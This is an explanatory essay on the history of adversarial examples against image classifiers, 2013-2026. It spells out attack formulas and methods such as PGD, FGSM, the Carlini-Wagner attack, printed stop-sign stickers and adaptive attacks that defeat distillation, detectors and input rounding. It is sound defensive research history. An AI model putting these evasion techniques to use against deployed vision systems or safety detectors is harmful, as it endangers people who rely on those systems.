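# Adversarial examples in image classifiers from 2013 to 2026, and how long a known AI problem can take to fix

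## What an adversarial example is and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine learning model give a wrong answer. In a common example, from *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples*, Athalye took a photograph of a cat that the image classifier Inception v3 labeled correctly and changed its pixel values by at most 0.8% of the brightness range, too little for a person to see. Inception v3 then labeled the picture "guacamole" with about 99% confidence.

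The mistake is harmless in itself, but its history matters because early notice of a problem helps only if a fix arrives in time. Researchers reported the weakness in December 2013, most of the field knew about it within about two years, and classifiers still have it in 2026, so we can measure how long this known problem has gone unfixed.

### Classifiers, loss and the input gradient

An image classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers, the red, green and blue brightness of every pixel, and returns one score per class. The class with the highest score is the classifier's answer. Most networks scale the scores to add up to 1 so that they can be treated as probabilities, which is where the "99%" for guacamole comes from.

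Most test images in this field come from two collections of labeled photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 color images in ten classes, such as frog, ship and truck, with 10,000 kept for testing. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three color values per pixel, so it consists of 3,072 whole numbers from 0 to 255. ImageNet has larger photographs and 1,000 classes. At a common size of 224 by 224 pixels, an ImageNet image consists of 150,528 numbers.

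What the function does with those numbers depends on its parameters, often many millions of them, and training is the process of setting them. It needs a loss: a single number L(f(x), y) that measures how badly the classifier f does on an image x whose correct label is y. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label. It is close to 0 when that probability is close to 1, and it grows without limit as the probability falls toward 0. The gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up a little. Training takes a small step in the opposite direction, over and over. In the notation of Pardo (2020), in *Adversarial Examples*, a set of university lecture slides, with θ for the parameters and η for the step size:

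θ ← θ − η · (gradient of L with respect to θ)

An attacker uses the same calculus on the other argument of the function. The parameters stay fixed, and the attacker computes the gradient with respect to the input: for each of the 3,072 numbers in the picture, how fast the loss would rise if that number went up a little. Then the attacker steps uphill, with α for the step size:

x ← x + α · (gradient of L with respect to x)

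An attacker can therefore use gradients to fool any network that gradient descent can train. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher who has broken many proposed defenses, says "If you can train your model, you can attack your model" in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*.

For the cat picture, Athalye arbitrarily chose "guacamole" as the target label and changed the pixels step by step along the gradient that raises that label's probability. After each step, the program reset any pixel value that was too far from the original to the edge of the allowed range. The printed loss values correspond to a guacamole probability of about 1.5% at step 10, 56% at step 20, 97% at step 30 and 99% at step 100, the last step.

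### Norms and the perturbation budget

The perturbation, written δ, is the list of amounts that the attacker adds to the numbers in the image. A norm measures the size of this change as a single number, and most papers use one of two norms. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any one number in the image. The l2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest norm the attacker is allowed.

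*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, set the budgets that most later work reports. For CIFAR-10 these are 8/255 in the l-infinity norm or 0.5 in the l2 norm, and for ImageNet, 4/255 in the l-infinity norm. These figures assume that brightness runs from 0 to 1 rather than 0 to 255. On the 0 to 255 scale, an l-infinity budget of 8/255 allows each value to change by up to 8, or about 3% of the range, so a value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128.

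That limit applies to each number separately, so the attacker can change all 3,072 at once, each in whichever direction does the most damage. Even if the attacker changes brightness only in whole steps, each number can take up to 17 values. One small picture therefore has up to 17 to the power of 3,072 permitted versions, a figure with 3,780 digits.

The l2 budget is shared across all the numbers in the image. An attacker could use all 0.5 on a single number, changing it by half the brightness range, or spread it evenly, changing each number by a little over two brightness steps. A perturbation that changes every number by the full l-infinity limit has an l2 norm of about 1.74, more than three times the l2 budget. Scores under the two budgets are therefore not comparable, and the l2 scores usually look better.

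### The attacker's problem and the threat model

With these pieces the attacker's task fits on one line. Given an image x with correct label y, find a δ such that

the highest-scoring class of f(x + δ) is not y, and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The first condition is awkward to search for directly, because the answer flips abruptly from one class to another and gives no hint of how close the flip is. The loss changes smoothly, so attackers usually solve a substitute problem:

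maximize L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard method. It takes many small steps along the input gradient and projects the result back inside the budget after each one. The attack on the cat was targeted PGD, which succeeds only if the classifier gives one particular wrong answer. The formulas above describe the untargeted form, in which any wrong answer counts as success.

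A budget is one part of a threat model, the stated assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and may change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defenses, treats the threat model as part of the defense, because without one nobody can say what would refute it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) gives an example of a complete claim: 90% accuracy against l-infinity changes of at most 0.031 (8/255), when the attacker has full access to the network. This claim is specific enough for anyone to try to disprove. An adversarial example with a change of 0.1 would be worth knowing about, but it would not disprove the claim because it exceeds the stated limit.

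The main distinction in what attackers know is between white-box and black-box. A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters and the defense, and can compute input gradients exactly. A black-box attacker can at most submit images and see the output, which may be the scores or only the winning label, and the number of tries may be limited. Researchers mostly test against white-box attackers, for two reasons. The first comes from cryptography, where designers have long assumed that the enemy will learn how the system works, and so keep only a small, replaceable key secret. The second is that a classifier that withstands every white-box attack also withstands every black-box attack within the same budget, while the reverse does not hold.

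### Clean, robust and certified accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier gets right. The best ordinary classifiers reach 99.50% on CIFAR-10 and 91.00% on ImageNet, according to figures collected in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026).

True robust accuracy is the share of test images for which no perturbation within the budget produces a wrong answer. It can't be computed exactly in practice for networks of useful size. Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for a single-layer network, which means that the running time of every known exact method rises steeply as the network grows. Papers therefore report robust accuracy as the share of test images that the classifier still gets right after the strongest attack anyone has tried on it.

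Clean and robust accuracy can be almost unrelated. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) measured an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. The network at the top of the RobustBench leaderboard in April 2026, which its developers had trained for robustness, had 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255. For about one test image in five, this network classifies the original correctly but the attacked version incorrectly. Its clean accuracy is also almost six percentage points below that of the best ordinary classifier. Bunzel complains that most robustness papers leave out this gap, because they never print the ordinary classifier's accuracy next to their own network's.

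Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which there is a mathematical proof that no change within the budget alters the correct answer. For one classifier and one budget, the quantities always line up in the same order:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ measured robust accuracy ≤ clean accuracy

A network's true robustness lies between the figure from the proof and the figure from the attack, and the gap can be wide. Proof methods often give figures far below the true robustness, especially when the developers did not design the network with the proof in mind. Carlini and colleagues also point out that a certificate covers only the images that were checked and guarantees nothing about other images.

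### Why a failed attack proves so little

A successful attack is stronger evidence than a failed one. It produces an altered image, and anyone can confirm the result in seconds by measuring the perturbation and running the classifier once, so no later discovery can overturn it. A failed attack shows only that one search, with one step size and one number of steps, found no adversarial example. The search may have missed one elsewhere among the permitted versions of the image, or the defense may have spoiled the gradients that the attack relies on while leaving the adversarial examples in place, a flaw called gradient masking.

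Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works, including attacks that nobody has invented. Every measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound. For the same network and test, a better attack can only lower this number. How far it falls depends on how hard people have tried to break the defense, so researchers came to insist on adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defense.

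Random testing is no substitute for testing with deliberate attacks, because it can easily miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials, where a million trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault. An attacker who follows the gradient searches for the fault instead of relying on chance. People with no interest in security also study adversarial examples, because if a determined adversary cannot make a system fail, accidents within the same limits will not either.

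### Why researchers chose the small-norm test

An attacker who could change an image without limit could replace the cat with a dog, and "dog" would then be the right answer. The small-norm rule is meant to prevent this. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe the norm as a proxy for visual similarity, which the field adopted for this reason. If the limit is so small that the true label cannot change, any switch from that label to another is an error, and a computer can count the errors without a person looking at the pictures.

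The proxy is a poor model of human eyesight. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard for a person to notice but is a large change as measured by any of these norms. At a sharp edge between black and white, the shift changes some pixel values by the full 255 steps, compared with a budget of eight. Two altered pictures can also be at the same l2 distance from an original even though one looks nearly untouched and the other plainly damaged.

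Their larger complaint was about security. They could not find a compelling example of a real product or service in which an attacker would have to keep the change invisible. Spammers, for example, compose their images from scratch. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, without knowing any machine learning.

Carlini and colleagues, who share one author with that critique, Ian Goodfellow, concede that the small-norm threat model is highly limited and defend working on it anyway. An attacker who may do more can also make small changes, so a classifier that fails the small-norm test will almost certainly fail against a more realistic opponent. Passing the test shows much less. Croce and colleagues and Rando and colleagues both sum this up as a necessary but not sufficient condition. The argument for "necessary" does lean on an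 assumption that the attacker can set pixel values directly. That is reasonable for a picture that someone uploads to a website. It is weaker for a sign that a camera sees from a moving car: when Athalye merely rotated the guacamole picture by 22.5 degrees, the attack stopped working. (A second version, with a budget of 8/255 and an attack that averaged over many rotations, survived being turned.)

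Rando and colleagues call the small-norm problem a toy problem. The goal is fixed, there is a numerical limit on how much the attacker can change the image, the search for attacks is largely automatic, and the result is a percentage. They argue that none of this holds for language models, since nobody has a formula for a "harmful" answer or a natural limit on what a user may type. They describe even the toy problem as still largely unsolved.

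## 2013 to 2017: discovery and recognition of the problem

### Spam filters and malicious PDF files

People were deliberately evading classifiers long before anyone spoke of adversarial examples. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field by two of its early researchers, traces the work back to 2004, when Dalvi and coauthors, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed how to get spam past a filter. These filters were linear, meaning they gave each word a weight and added up the weights of the words in a message. A spammer therefore did best to start with the words that had the largest weights, misspelling those that suggested spam and adding those that suggested legitimate mail. A few changes were enough, and the message stayed readable. Before 2010, researchers were already trying to counter this by spreading the weights more evenly, so that the spammer had to change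 more words.

Some hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be safer. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov attacked their own nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files, and their most aggressive strategy worked on only 0.025% of the files. Biggio and Roli think the attack failed because it was suited to linear classifiers. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues, including Šrndić and Laskov, tried an attack that followed the gradient of the classifier's score. The attacker could only add keywords to a PDF, because removing them might break the file, but a linear detector still missed almost every malicious file after five to ten additions. An attacker who could not see the detector and trained a substitute on just 100 files did only slightly worse.

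Neural networks looked harder to fool in this test than they were. Their score was almost flat for most malicious files, so the gradient was close to zero and the attack stopped after a few steps. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled each file toward typical harmless ones, the attack succeeded much more often. The flat score was an accidental case of gradient masking, since nobody had built these networks as a defense.

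### December 2013: the same weakness in deep networks

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues described the problem in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They were trying to understand what deep networks had learned, according to Biggio and Roli, and looked for the smallest change to an image that would change the network's classification. They expected to see the background or the shape of the object change, but the changes they found were almost invisible.

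Their search starts from an image x and a wrong label t, and looks for a perturbation δ that will

minimize c · ‖δ‖ + L(f(x + δ), t), with every pixel value of x + δ between 0 and 1.

The first term keeps the change small, and the second falls as the network gives t a higher probability. The constant c sets the balance between them, and the researchers tried different values to find a small change that still produced the label t. They solved the problem for each value with L-BFGS, a standard optimization method that uses gradients and an estimate of how they change. The method was slow but worked on every image they tried.

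"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) reported tests of small, deliberately computed image changes on quite different networks. Some were small classifiers for MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits. Another was AlexNet, a well-known ImageNet classifier, and another was a network with about a billion parameters trained on some ten million YouTube images. The paper shows randomly chosen photographs, all of which AlexNet labeled "ostrich" after the change. The average distortion was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two steps on the usual 0 to 255 brightness scale.

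Random noise caused far fewer errors than adversarial perturbations did. On the digits, adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard for people to read, but the classifier still got 51% of them right.

The more troubling result was that adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an example made for one network also works on another. Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves and trained separate networks on each. Adversarial examples made for a network trained on the first half gave a network trained on the second half an error rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for random noise of the same size. The effect was weak, but these were the smallest perturbations that worked on the original network. When the researchers enlarged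 the perturbations from 0.06 to 0.1, the second network's error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise of that size. The enlarged examples produced a 98% error rate when transferred between two networks of different shapes trained on the same half.

Because adversarial examples can transfer between networks, an attacker can fool a company's classifier without seeing it. The attacker trains another classifier for the same task, finds images that fool it, and submits them to the company's. Transfer also rules out the explanation that each network just has a few odd faults of its own, since networks with no training images in common shared many of the same mistakes.

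Szegedy and colleagues had only a tentative explanation for this. They suggested that adversarial examples might sit in tiny pockets scattered through the space of images, much as the rational numbers are scattered among the reals. These pockets would be so rare that ordinary test images never land in one, yet nearly every test image would be close to one.

### The linearity argument and the fast gradient sign method

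In 2014, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that adversarial examples don't require such strange geometry. Even a plain linear model is vulnerable to them if it has enough inputs.

A linear model can score an image the size of those in CIFAR-10 by multiplying each of the image's 3,072 numbers by a weight and adding up the results. Suppose every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01 and the budget is 8/255 in the l-infinity norm, so each number can change by at most 8/255. An attacker who knows the weights raises every number that has a positive weight by 8/255 and lowers every number that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change raises the score by only 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.0003, but all 3,072 changes together raise it by about 0.96.

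Now suppose the attacker picks the direction of each change by tossing a coin. Most of the effects cancel out, and the typical total grows only with the square root of the number of inputs. The square root of 3,072 is about 55, so the score typically moves by 55 × 0.0003, or about 0.017. If changing the answer takes a shift of 0.5, the aligned perturbation does it easily and the random one almost never does. Random changes would have to be 55 times larger to match the aligned one's effect, which is more than the whole range from black to white.

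With n inputs and an average weight size of m, the aligned change moves the score by ε · m · n. The budget ε does not shrink as the image grows, so an attacker can move the score further on a larger image. With the same weights and the 150,528 numbers of an ImageNet picture, the aligned change would move the score by about 47 and the random one by about 0.12.

Deep networks are not linear, of course. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough, because their designers choose components that behave almost linearly in order to make training easier. If so, an attacker can treat the loss as a straight line around the image and take one big step:

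δ = ε · sign(gradient of L with respect to x)

The fast gradient sign method keeps only the sign of each entry in the gradient, so it moves every number in the image up or down by the full budget. It needs one gradient calculation per image, whereas the L-BFGS search needed many. In the paper's best-known illustration, a change of about one brightness step per pixel made the ImageNet classifier GoogLeNet label a panda as a gibbon.

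On MNIST, one such step with a budget of 0.25, a quarter of the brightness range, gave a neural network an error rate of 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. That is a large change, but the digits are nearly pure black and white, so people can still read them easily.

Several side experiments fit the argument. A network trained on images with random noise still had an error rate of 86% to 90% under attack, as one would expect if random changes mostly cancel out. Averaging the answers of twelve networks did not help either, with an error rate of 91.1%. The researchers also gave adversarial examples made for a deep network to a simple linear classifier. When both got an example wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues took this as a sign that networks trained for the same task end up with similar weights, which would explain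 transfer. They also found that adversarial examples fill broad regions along the gradient direction rather than tiny pockets.

The argument explains well why tiny changes can add up and why noise is a poor test, but it is less convincing as a full account of deep networks. Measurements in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) showed that networks are less linear along the fast gradient sign direction than along a random one, contrary to the argument's assumption. Researchers have since proposed several other causes, but the attack works regardless of which is right.

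### Does it survive a camera?

Up to this point, attackers had fed altered pixel values directly into the classifier. Printing and photographing an image adds blur, noise and color errors, and researchers could reasonably hope that these would erase the small changes the attack relied on.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, simply tried it. They made adversarial versions of ImageNet pictures for the classifier Inception v3, printed them on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone in ordinary indoor light. Then a program cropped each picture out of the photo and ran the classifier on it. They used 102 pictures for each setting and did nothing to help the perturbations survive. These are the accuracies at a budget of 16/255:

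| Attack | Accuracy on the original files | Accuracy on photos of the prints |
|---|---|---|
| One step (fast gradient sign) | 36.3% | 36.4% |
| Many small steps away from the correct label | 28.4% | 49.0% |
| Many small steps toward the least likely label | 1.0% | 60.0% |

The classifier scored between 71% and 80% on photos of the unaltered pictures. With only 102 pictures, differences of a few points could be chance, but the crude one-step attack clearly worked as well on photos of the printed pictures as on the original files, while the attack that was almost perfect on the files lost most of its effect. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that many small steps produce subtler patterns, which printing and photographing destroy more easily. A phone app that used a different model also misclassified some of the printed pictures, and the team showed this live at GeekPwn 2016, a hacking contest.

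The subtle patterns could be made to work in print by designing the attack to account for printing and photographing. In a later version of the print test, *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024), such attacks reduced accuracy to zero in many cases, with perturbation budgets between 2/255 and 16/255.

In *Accessorize to a crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues attacked a face recognition system with a visible pattern rather than an imperceptible change. They printed the pattern on eyeglass frames that let the wearer avoid recognition or pass for another person. The attack could greatly change the pixels on the frames but no others, and the optimization penalized colors that a printer could not reproduce. A photograph reprinted in the survey *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020) shows one of the researchers, Lujo Bauer, wearing the frames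 that let him pass for the actress Milla Jovovich. The conditions favored the attacker because pose, distance and light varied little.

In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) pointed out that a car sees a sign from many distances and angles. If nobody could make adversarial examples that worked from most viewpoints, they wrote, the problem might be only "a curiosity with little practical impact". They printed adversarial stop signs and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 meters. Of the perturbations from a many-step attack, 32% stopped working at 0.5 meters and 86% at 1.5 meters. However, the detector found only 65% of the unaltered prints at 0.5 meters and 28% at 1.5 meters.

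It took only months for someone to make them. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, built the change of viewpoint into the attack. At each step their program generates a batch of random views of the object, with different angles, distances, lighting and camera noise, and follows the gradient of the average result:

maximize the average, over random views v, of [log P(target label | v(x′)) − λ · distance between v(x′) and v(x)]

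Here x′ is the altered version of x, and λ sets how heavily a visible difference between them counts against x′. For a solid object, x is the color pattern on its surface, and a view is a computer rendering of the object with that pattern. The team had a toy turtle 3D-printed with an altered pattern and took 100 photos of it from many sides. Inception v3 labeled it "rifle", the team's randomly chosen target, in 82 photos, gave another wrong answer in 16, and recognized a turtle in two. It labeled a printed baseball "espresso" in 59 photos and recognized a baseball in 10. The classifier had recognized both objects every time without the altered patterns.

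Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, attacked stop signs. Their method also averages over many views, but it includes real photos of signs taken at different distances and angles, and it confines the changes to a few patches. It produced black and white stickers that look like ordinary graffiti. In tests from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away, a classifier for US road signs classified the stickered stop sign as "Speed Limit 45" every time. In video from a car driving toward the sign at up to 20 mph, it did so in 84.8% of the frames tested. A second design, which imitated graffiti lettering, had the same effect in 66.67% of the tests from fixed positions.

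These conditions still favored the attack. The researchers had trained the classifier themselves, knew its parameters, and cropped the sign out of each picture by hand. With partly random cropping, the success rate fell to 70%. A real car also needs a detector to find the sign in the scene first. Lu and colleagues made this point in a reply, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017).

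The qualifier "currently" was needed, because two months later, in December, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) reported in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* an attack that worked on two standard detectors. It worked in some cases with physical objects, although it needed large perturbations. The same researchers had written in July that there was no need to worry.

None of these experiments attacked a product in use, and the glasses and stickers changed images far more than any small-norm limit allows. But the experiments showed that nobody could count on a camera to remove adversarial changes from the input.

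### When the field took notice

The date when the problem became widely recognized depends on which researchers are counted. Computer security researchers had known about evasion for years. They held a workshop on machine learning in adversarial environments at the NIPS conference in 2007, and their yearly workshop on AI and security reached its tenth edition in 2017. Biggio and Roli complain that newcomers to the field thought it began in 2014 and then rediscovered much of what was already known.

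People who build deep networks began paying attention to adversarial examples in 2014. By the end of that year, Goodfellow and colleagues could cite two attempts to make networks more resistant. In December 2017, Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 papers on the subject from the previous two years. Based on that count, wide recognition among researchers dates from around the end of 2015, two years after the paper by Szegedy and colleagues. It could arguably be dated to 2016, because the count does not show how many of the papers came early in that period.

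The signs of recognition are clearer from 2016 onward. By October, newcomers could use a shared library of attack code, described in the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), instead of programming the attacks from scratch. In November, the Schneier on Security blog post *Fooling Facial Recognition Systems* (2016) brought the eyeglass frames to a general security audience. A year later, the introduction to *When Not to Classify* (2017) called adversarial learning "a hot topic" in both security and machine learning.

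The choice between 2015 and 2016 makes little difference when measuring how long a fix takes, but the starting point matters more. Counting from the spam filters of 2004 would add almost ten years, but those systems were much simpler, so December 2013 is the fairer start for image classifiers.

### What researchers expected

Early researchers were hopeful about a fix, though they set no date for one. Szegedy and colleagues suggested two approaches. The first was to mix adversarial examples into the training data, which in a first trial on MNIST improved accuracy on ordinary test images. The second was to use training to try to lower the limit on how much a network can magnify a small change in its input. Multiplying the limits for each layer gives a limit for the whole network, and if that number is small enough, no adversarial example can exist within a given distance of an image. For AlexNet,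 the limits of the eight main layers multiply to nearly 800,000, which is too large to give a useful guarantee. Each approach was an early form of one of the two families of defense that later held up.

Goodfellow and colleagues called knowing about the flaw "an opportunity to fix it". Their fast gradient sign attack needed so little computation that a network could train on new adversarial examples at every step, which made the first suggested fix practical. On MNIST, this training cut the error rate under the attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. That must have looked like rapid progress on a one-year-old problem, but the test used the same one-step attack that the network had trained on.

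The same paper also suggests that the weakness may be inherent in the method, because the near-linearity that makes networks easy to train may also make them easy to attack. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that one might conclude that these kinds of models are "intrinsically flawed", and they hoped that better optimization methods would one day make more nonlinear models trainable. Every model they had tried that was nonlinear enough to resist the attack also failed to fit its training data well.

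## 2015 to 2018: the first defenses and how they were broken

### Defensive distillation

Training on adversarial examples, as Goodfellow and colleagues did in 2014, prepares a network for the attack that produced them and perhaps for no other. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a defense that needs no adversarial examples at all. It concerns the last step of the classifier, where a function called softmax turns the raw class scores, or logits, into probabilities. With z for the logits and T for a setting called the temperature:

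probability of class i = exp(z_i / T) ÷ (sum of exp(z_j / T) over all classes j)

Ordinary networks use a temperature of T = 1, and a higher one makes the probabilities more equal. With two classes and logits of 5 and 0, the probabilities are 99.3% and 0.7% at T = 1, but 51.2% and 48.8% at T = 100.

Distillation was originally a way to train a small network to imitate a large one. Papernot and colleagues used two networks of the same size. They trained the first at a high temperature and recorded its probabilities for each training image. They then trained the second at the same temperature, using those probabilities as labels. A badly written 7, for example, might be labeled "60% seven, 40% one". To classify images, they used the second network with the temperature set back to 1. They expected training on these probabilities to make the network less overconfident and its output change more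 gradually around each image.

Papernot and colleagues tested distillation with their own attack, which makes large changes to a few pixels and can alter at most 112 values per image. They took 100 images from each dataset and tried to make the network misclassify every image as each of the nine wrong classes. At a distillation temperature of T = 100, the attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy changed by less than 1.4 percentage points, and the input gradients shrank by factors of up to 10^30. The researchers cautioned that other attacks might still work, but also wrote that distillation "does not start an arms race", since they saw no way for an attacker to exploit knowing about it.

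The tiny gradients had a simpler explanation, although these figures gave readers in early 2016 good reason to think that a fix was close. During training, the softmax divides every logit by 100, so the network learns to produce logits about 100 times larger to compensate. At T = 1, the softmax uses these larger logits undivided. If the correct class leads by 5 in an ordinary network, it leads by about 500 in the distilled one, and the probability of the other class is around 10^−217. The usual 32-bit number format cannot hold anything smaller than about 10^−45, so the computer rounds both the probability and the gradient to zero. An attack that follows the gradient then has no direction to move in, but the boundaries between classes have not moved, because multiplying all the logits by 100 does not change which one is largest.

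In July 2016, eight months after the defense appeared, Carlini and Wagner confirmed the effect in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. The average total size of the logits was 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. They modified the original attack by dividing the logits by T again before computing the gradient and making two other small changes. The modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 36 pixels on average. The same attack succeeded 86% of the time on an ordinary network, but they warned that this comparison was not entirely fair because they had tuned the attack to distilled networks.

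That same month, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defense also withstood the fast gradient sign method, which doesn't conflict with the other result.

### The Carlini and Wagner attack

In August 2016 the same pair published a stronger attack in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), and it became a standard test for new defenses. Like the 2013 search by Szegedy and colleagues, the attack balances the size of the change to the image against a loss. Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses to find a better one. Cross-entropy did worst, and the best loss found adversarial examples about three times closer to the original image than cross-entropy did.

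Cross-entropy did badly because its gradient is extremely small near the original image and roughly half a million times larger near the adversarial example. A single constant c has to balance the two parts of the search, and no value suits both places. The version of the attack for the l2 norm avoids this by working on the logits Z directly:

minimize ‖δ‖² + c · max(largest logit of any other class − logit of the target class, −κ)

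With κ = 0, the second term falls to zero as soon as the target class has the highest logit, and from then on the search only shrinks the change. A larger κ makes the search continue until the target class leads by that margin. The calculation doesn't use the softmax, so the rounding that protected distilled networks doesn't affect it.

Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on 100% of images against distilled networks, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 and in all three norms they tried. Distillation did force the attack to make somewhat larger changes. For a randomly chosen target, the average l2 change rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Raising the temperature did not increase the distance (the correlation was −0.05). Papernot and colleagues had seen their attack fail more often at higher temperatures and had taken this as growing robustness.

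Carlini and Wagner also broke the defense without using its gradients. They made adversarial examples that an ordinary MNIST network misclassified with high confidence (κ = 40), and nearly all of them also fooled the distilled network. They proposed routinely testing defenses this way, because a defense that only blocks gradients will fail. By May 2017, the follow-up paper *Extending Defensive Distillation* had acknowledged that attackers could evade the original method and proposed a variant.

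### Ten detectors

Some defenses tried to detect adversarial examples and reject them, rather than classify them correctly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from the first seven papers to take this approach. Six of those papers had appeared between December 2016 and April 2017, and the test came out in May, so their detectors lasted between one and five months before they were broken. The developers of seven detectors had not released their code, so Carlini and Wagner rebuilt those from the descriptions.

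Carlini and Wagner first tested the ten detectors against an attacker who did not know a detector was present. Even then, six did much worse than their developers had believed, mostly because the developers had tested them on weak attacks. One detector, a small network that reads the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of adversarial examples from simple attacks. Against Carlini and Wagner's own attack, the best version they could train caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary images.

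Next they assumed an attacker who knows the detector and its parameters. For several detectors, they combined the classifier and the detector into one function with an extra class, "adversarial", which it outputs whenever the detector flags an input. They then ran their usual attack on this function, because any input it assigns to an ordinary wrong class has fooled both parts. One of the ten detectors was already built this way, as a classifier with an eleventh class. It had caught 98.5% of the adversarial digits made by an attacker who did not know about it, but an attacker who did know succeeded every time, with changes only 10% larger on average than those needed to fool an unprotected network.

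Other detectors relied on a supposed difference between adversarial and natural images. One used principal component analysis, which rewrites each image as a sum of fixed patterns, ordered from those that vary most across the dataset to those that vary least. The last patterns contributed far more to adversarial digits than to natural ones. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the border of MNIST images, which is almost always pure black. Attacks had been changing the border pixels slightly, and an attacker could leave them alone. CIFAR-10 images have no such border, and the difference disappeared on that dataset. Another detector checked whether the network's last hidden layer responded to an image much as it did to training images of the same class. On CIFAR-10, 80% of adversarial examples looked more typical by this measure than the original images.

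The hardest detector to beat ran the classifier 30 times, randomly switching off parts of it, and flagged any image on which the answers varied too much. The combined-function attack failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. A tester who stopped there might have called the defense robust. Carlini and Wagner traced the failure to the same scaling problem, because the detector measured variation in the probabilities rather than the logits. They replaced the loss with a sum over several fixed versions of the randomized network, and success rose to 98%. On CIFAR-10, the average l2 change had to be about five times larger, at 1.1, but it was still invisible. They considered this the only one of the ten detectors that they had not completely broken.

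To build an adaptive attack like this one, a person has to work out why the existing attacks fail, and sometimes has to try again. The recommendations in the 2017 paper are simple: use a strong attack, assume that the attacker knows about the defense, and test on something harder than MNIST. Carlini and Wagner wrote that most of the papers they examined followed none of this advice.

### How rounding can hide an adversarial example

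Defensive distillation and rounding the input are both examples of gradient masking. A classifier with a single input is enough to show how rounding masks the gradient.

Suppose the input x is one brightness value between 0 and 1, and the classifier computes the score s(x) = x − 0.48. It outputs "light" if the score is positive and "dark" otherwise. The slope of s is 1 everywhere, so an attacker who wants "light" knows to raise x. A defender rounds x to the nearest tenth before classifying it, hoping to erase small perturbations. The attacker starts from x = 0.42, which is correctly classified as dark, and can change it by at most 0.1.

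At x = 0.42, the rounded value is 0.4 and the score is −0.08. Both stay the same if x rises to 0.421, so the slope is zero and PGD stays at 0.42 however many steps it takes. A test with PGD would count this input as robust. But x = 0.46 is within the budget, and it rounds to 0.5, which gives a score of 0.02 and the answer "light". The rounding only moved the boundary from 0.48 to 0.45, which in this case is closer to the input.

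The attacker can get around this by using the rounding when computing the answer and ignoring it when computing the gradient. Rounding changes x only a little, so the attacker treats the rounded value as if it rose and fell exactly as x does, with a slope of 1. The estimated slope of the whole classifier is then also 1, so the attacker increases x. In steps of 0.02, x moves to 0.44, which still rounds to 0.4, and then to 0.46, where the answer flips.

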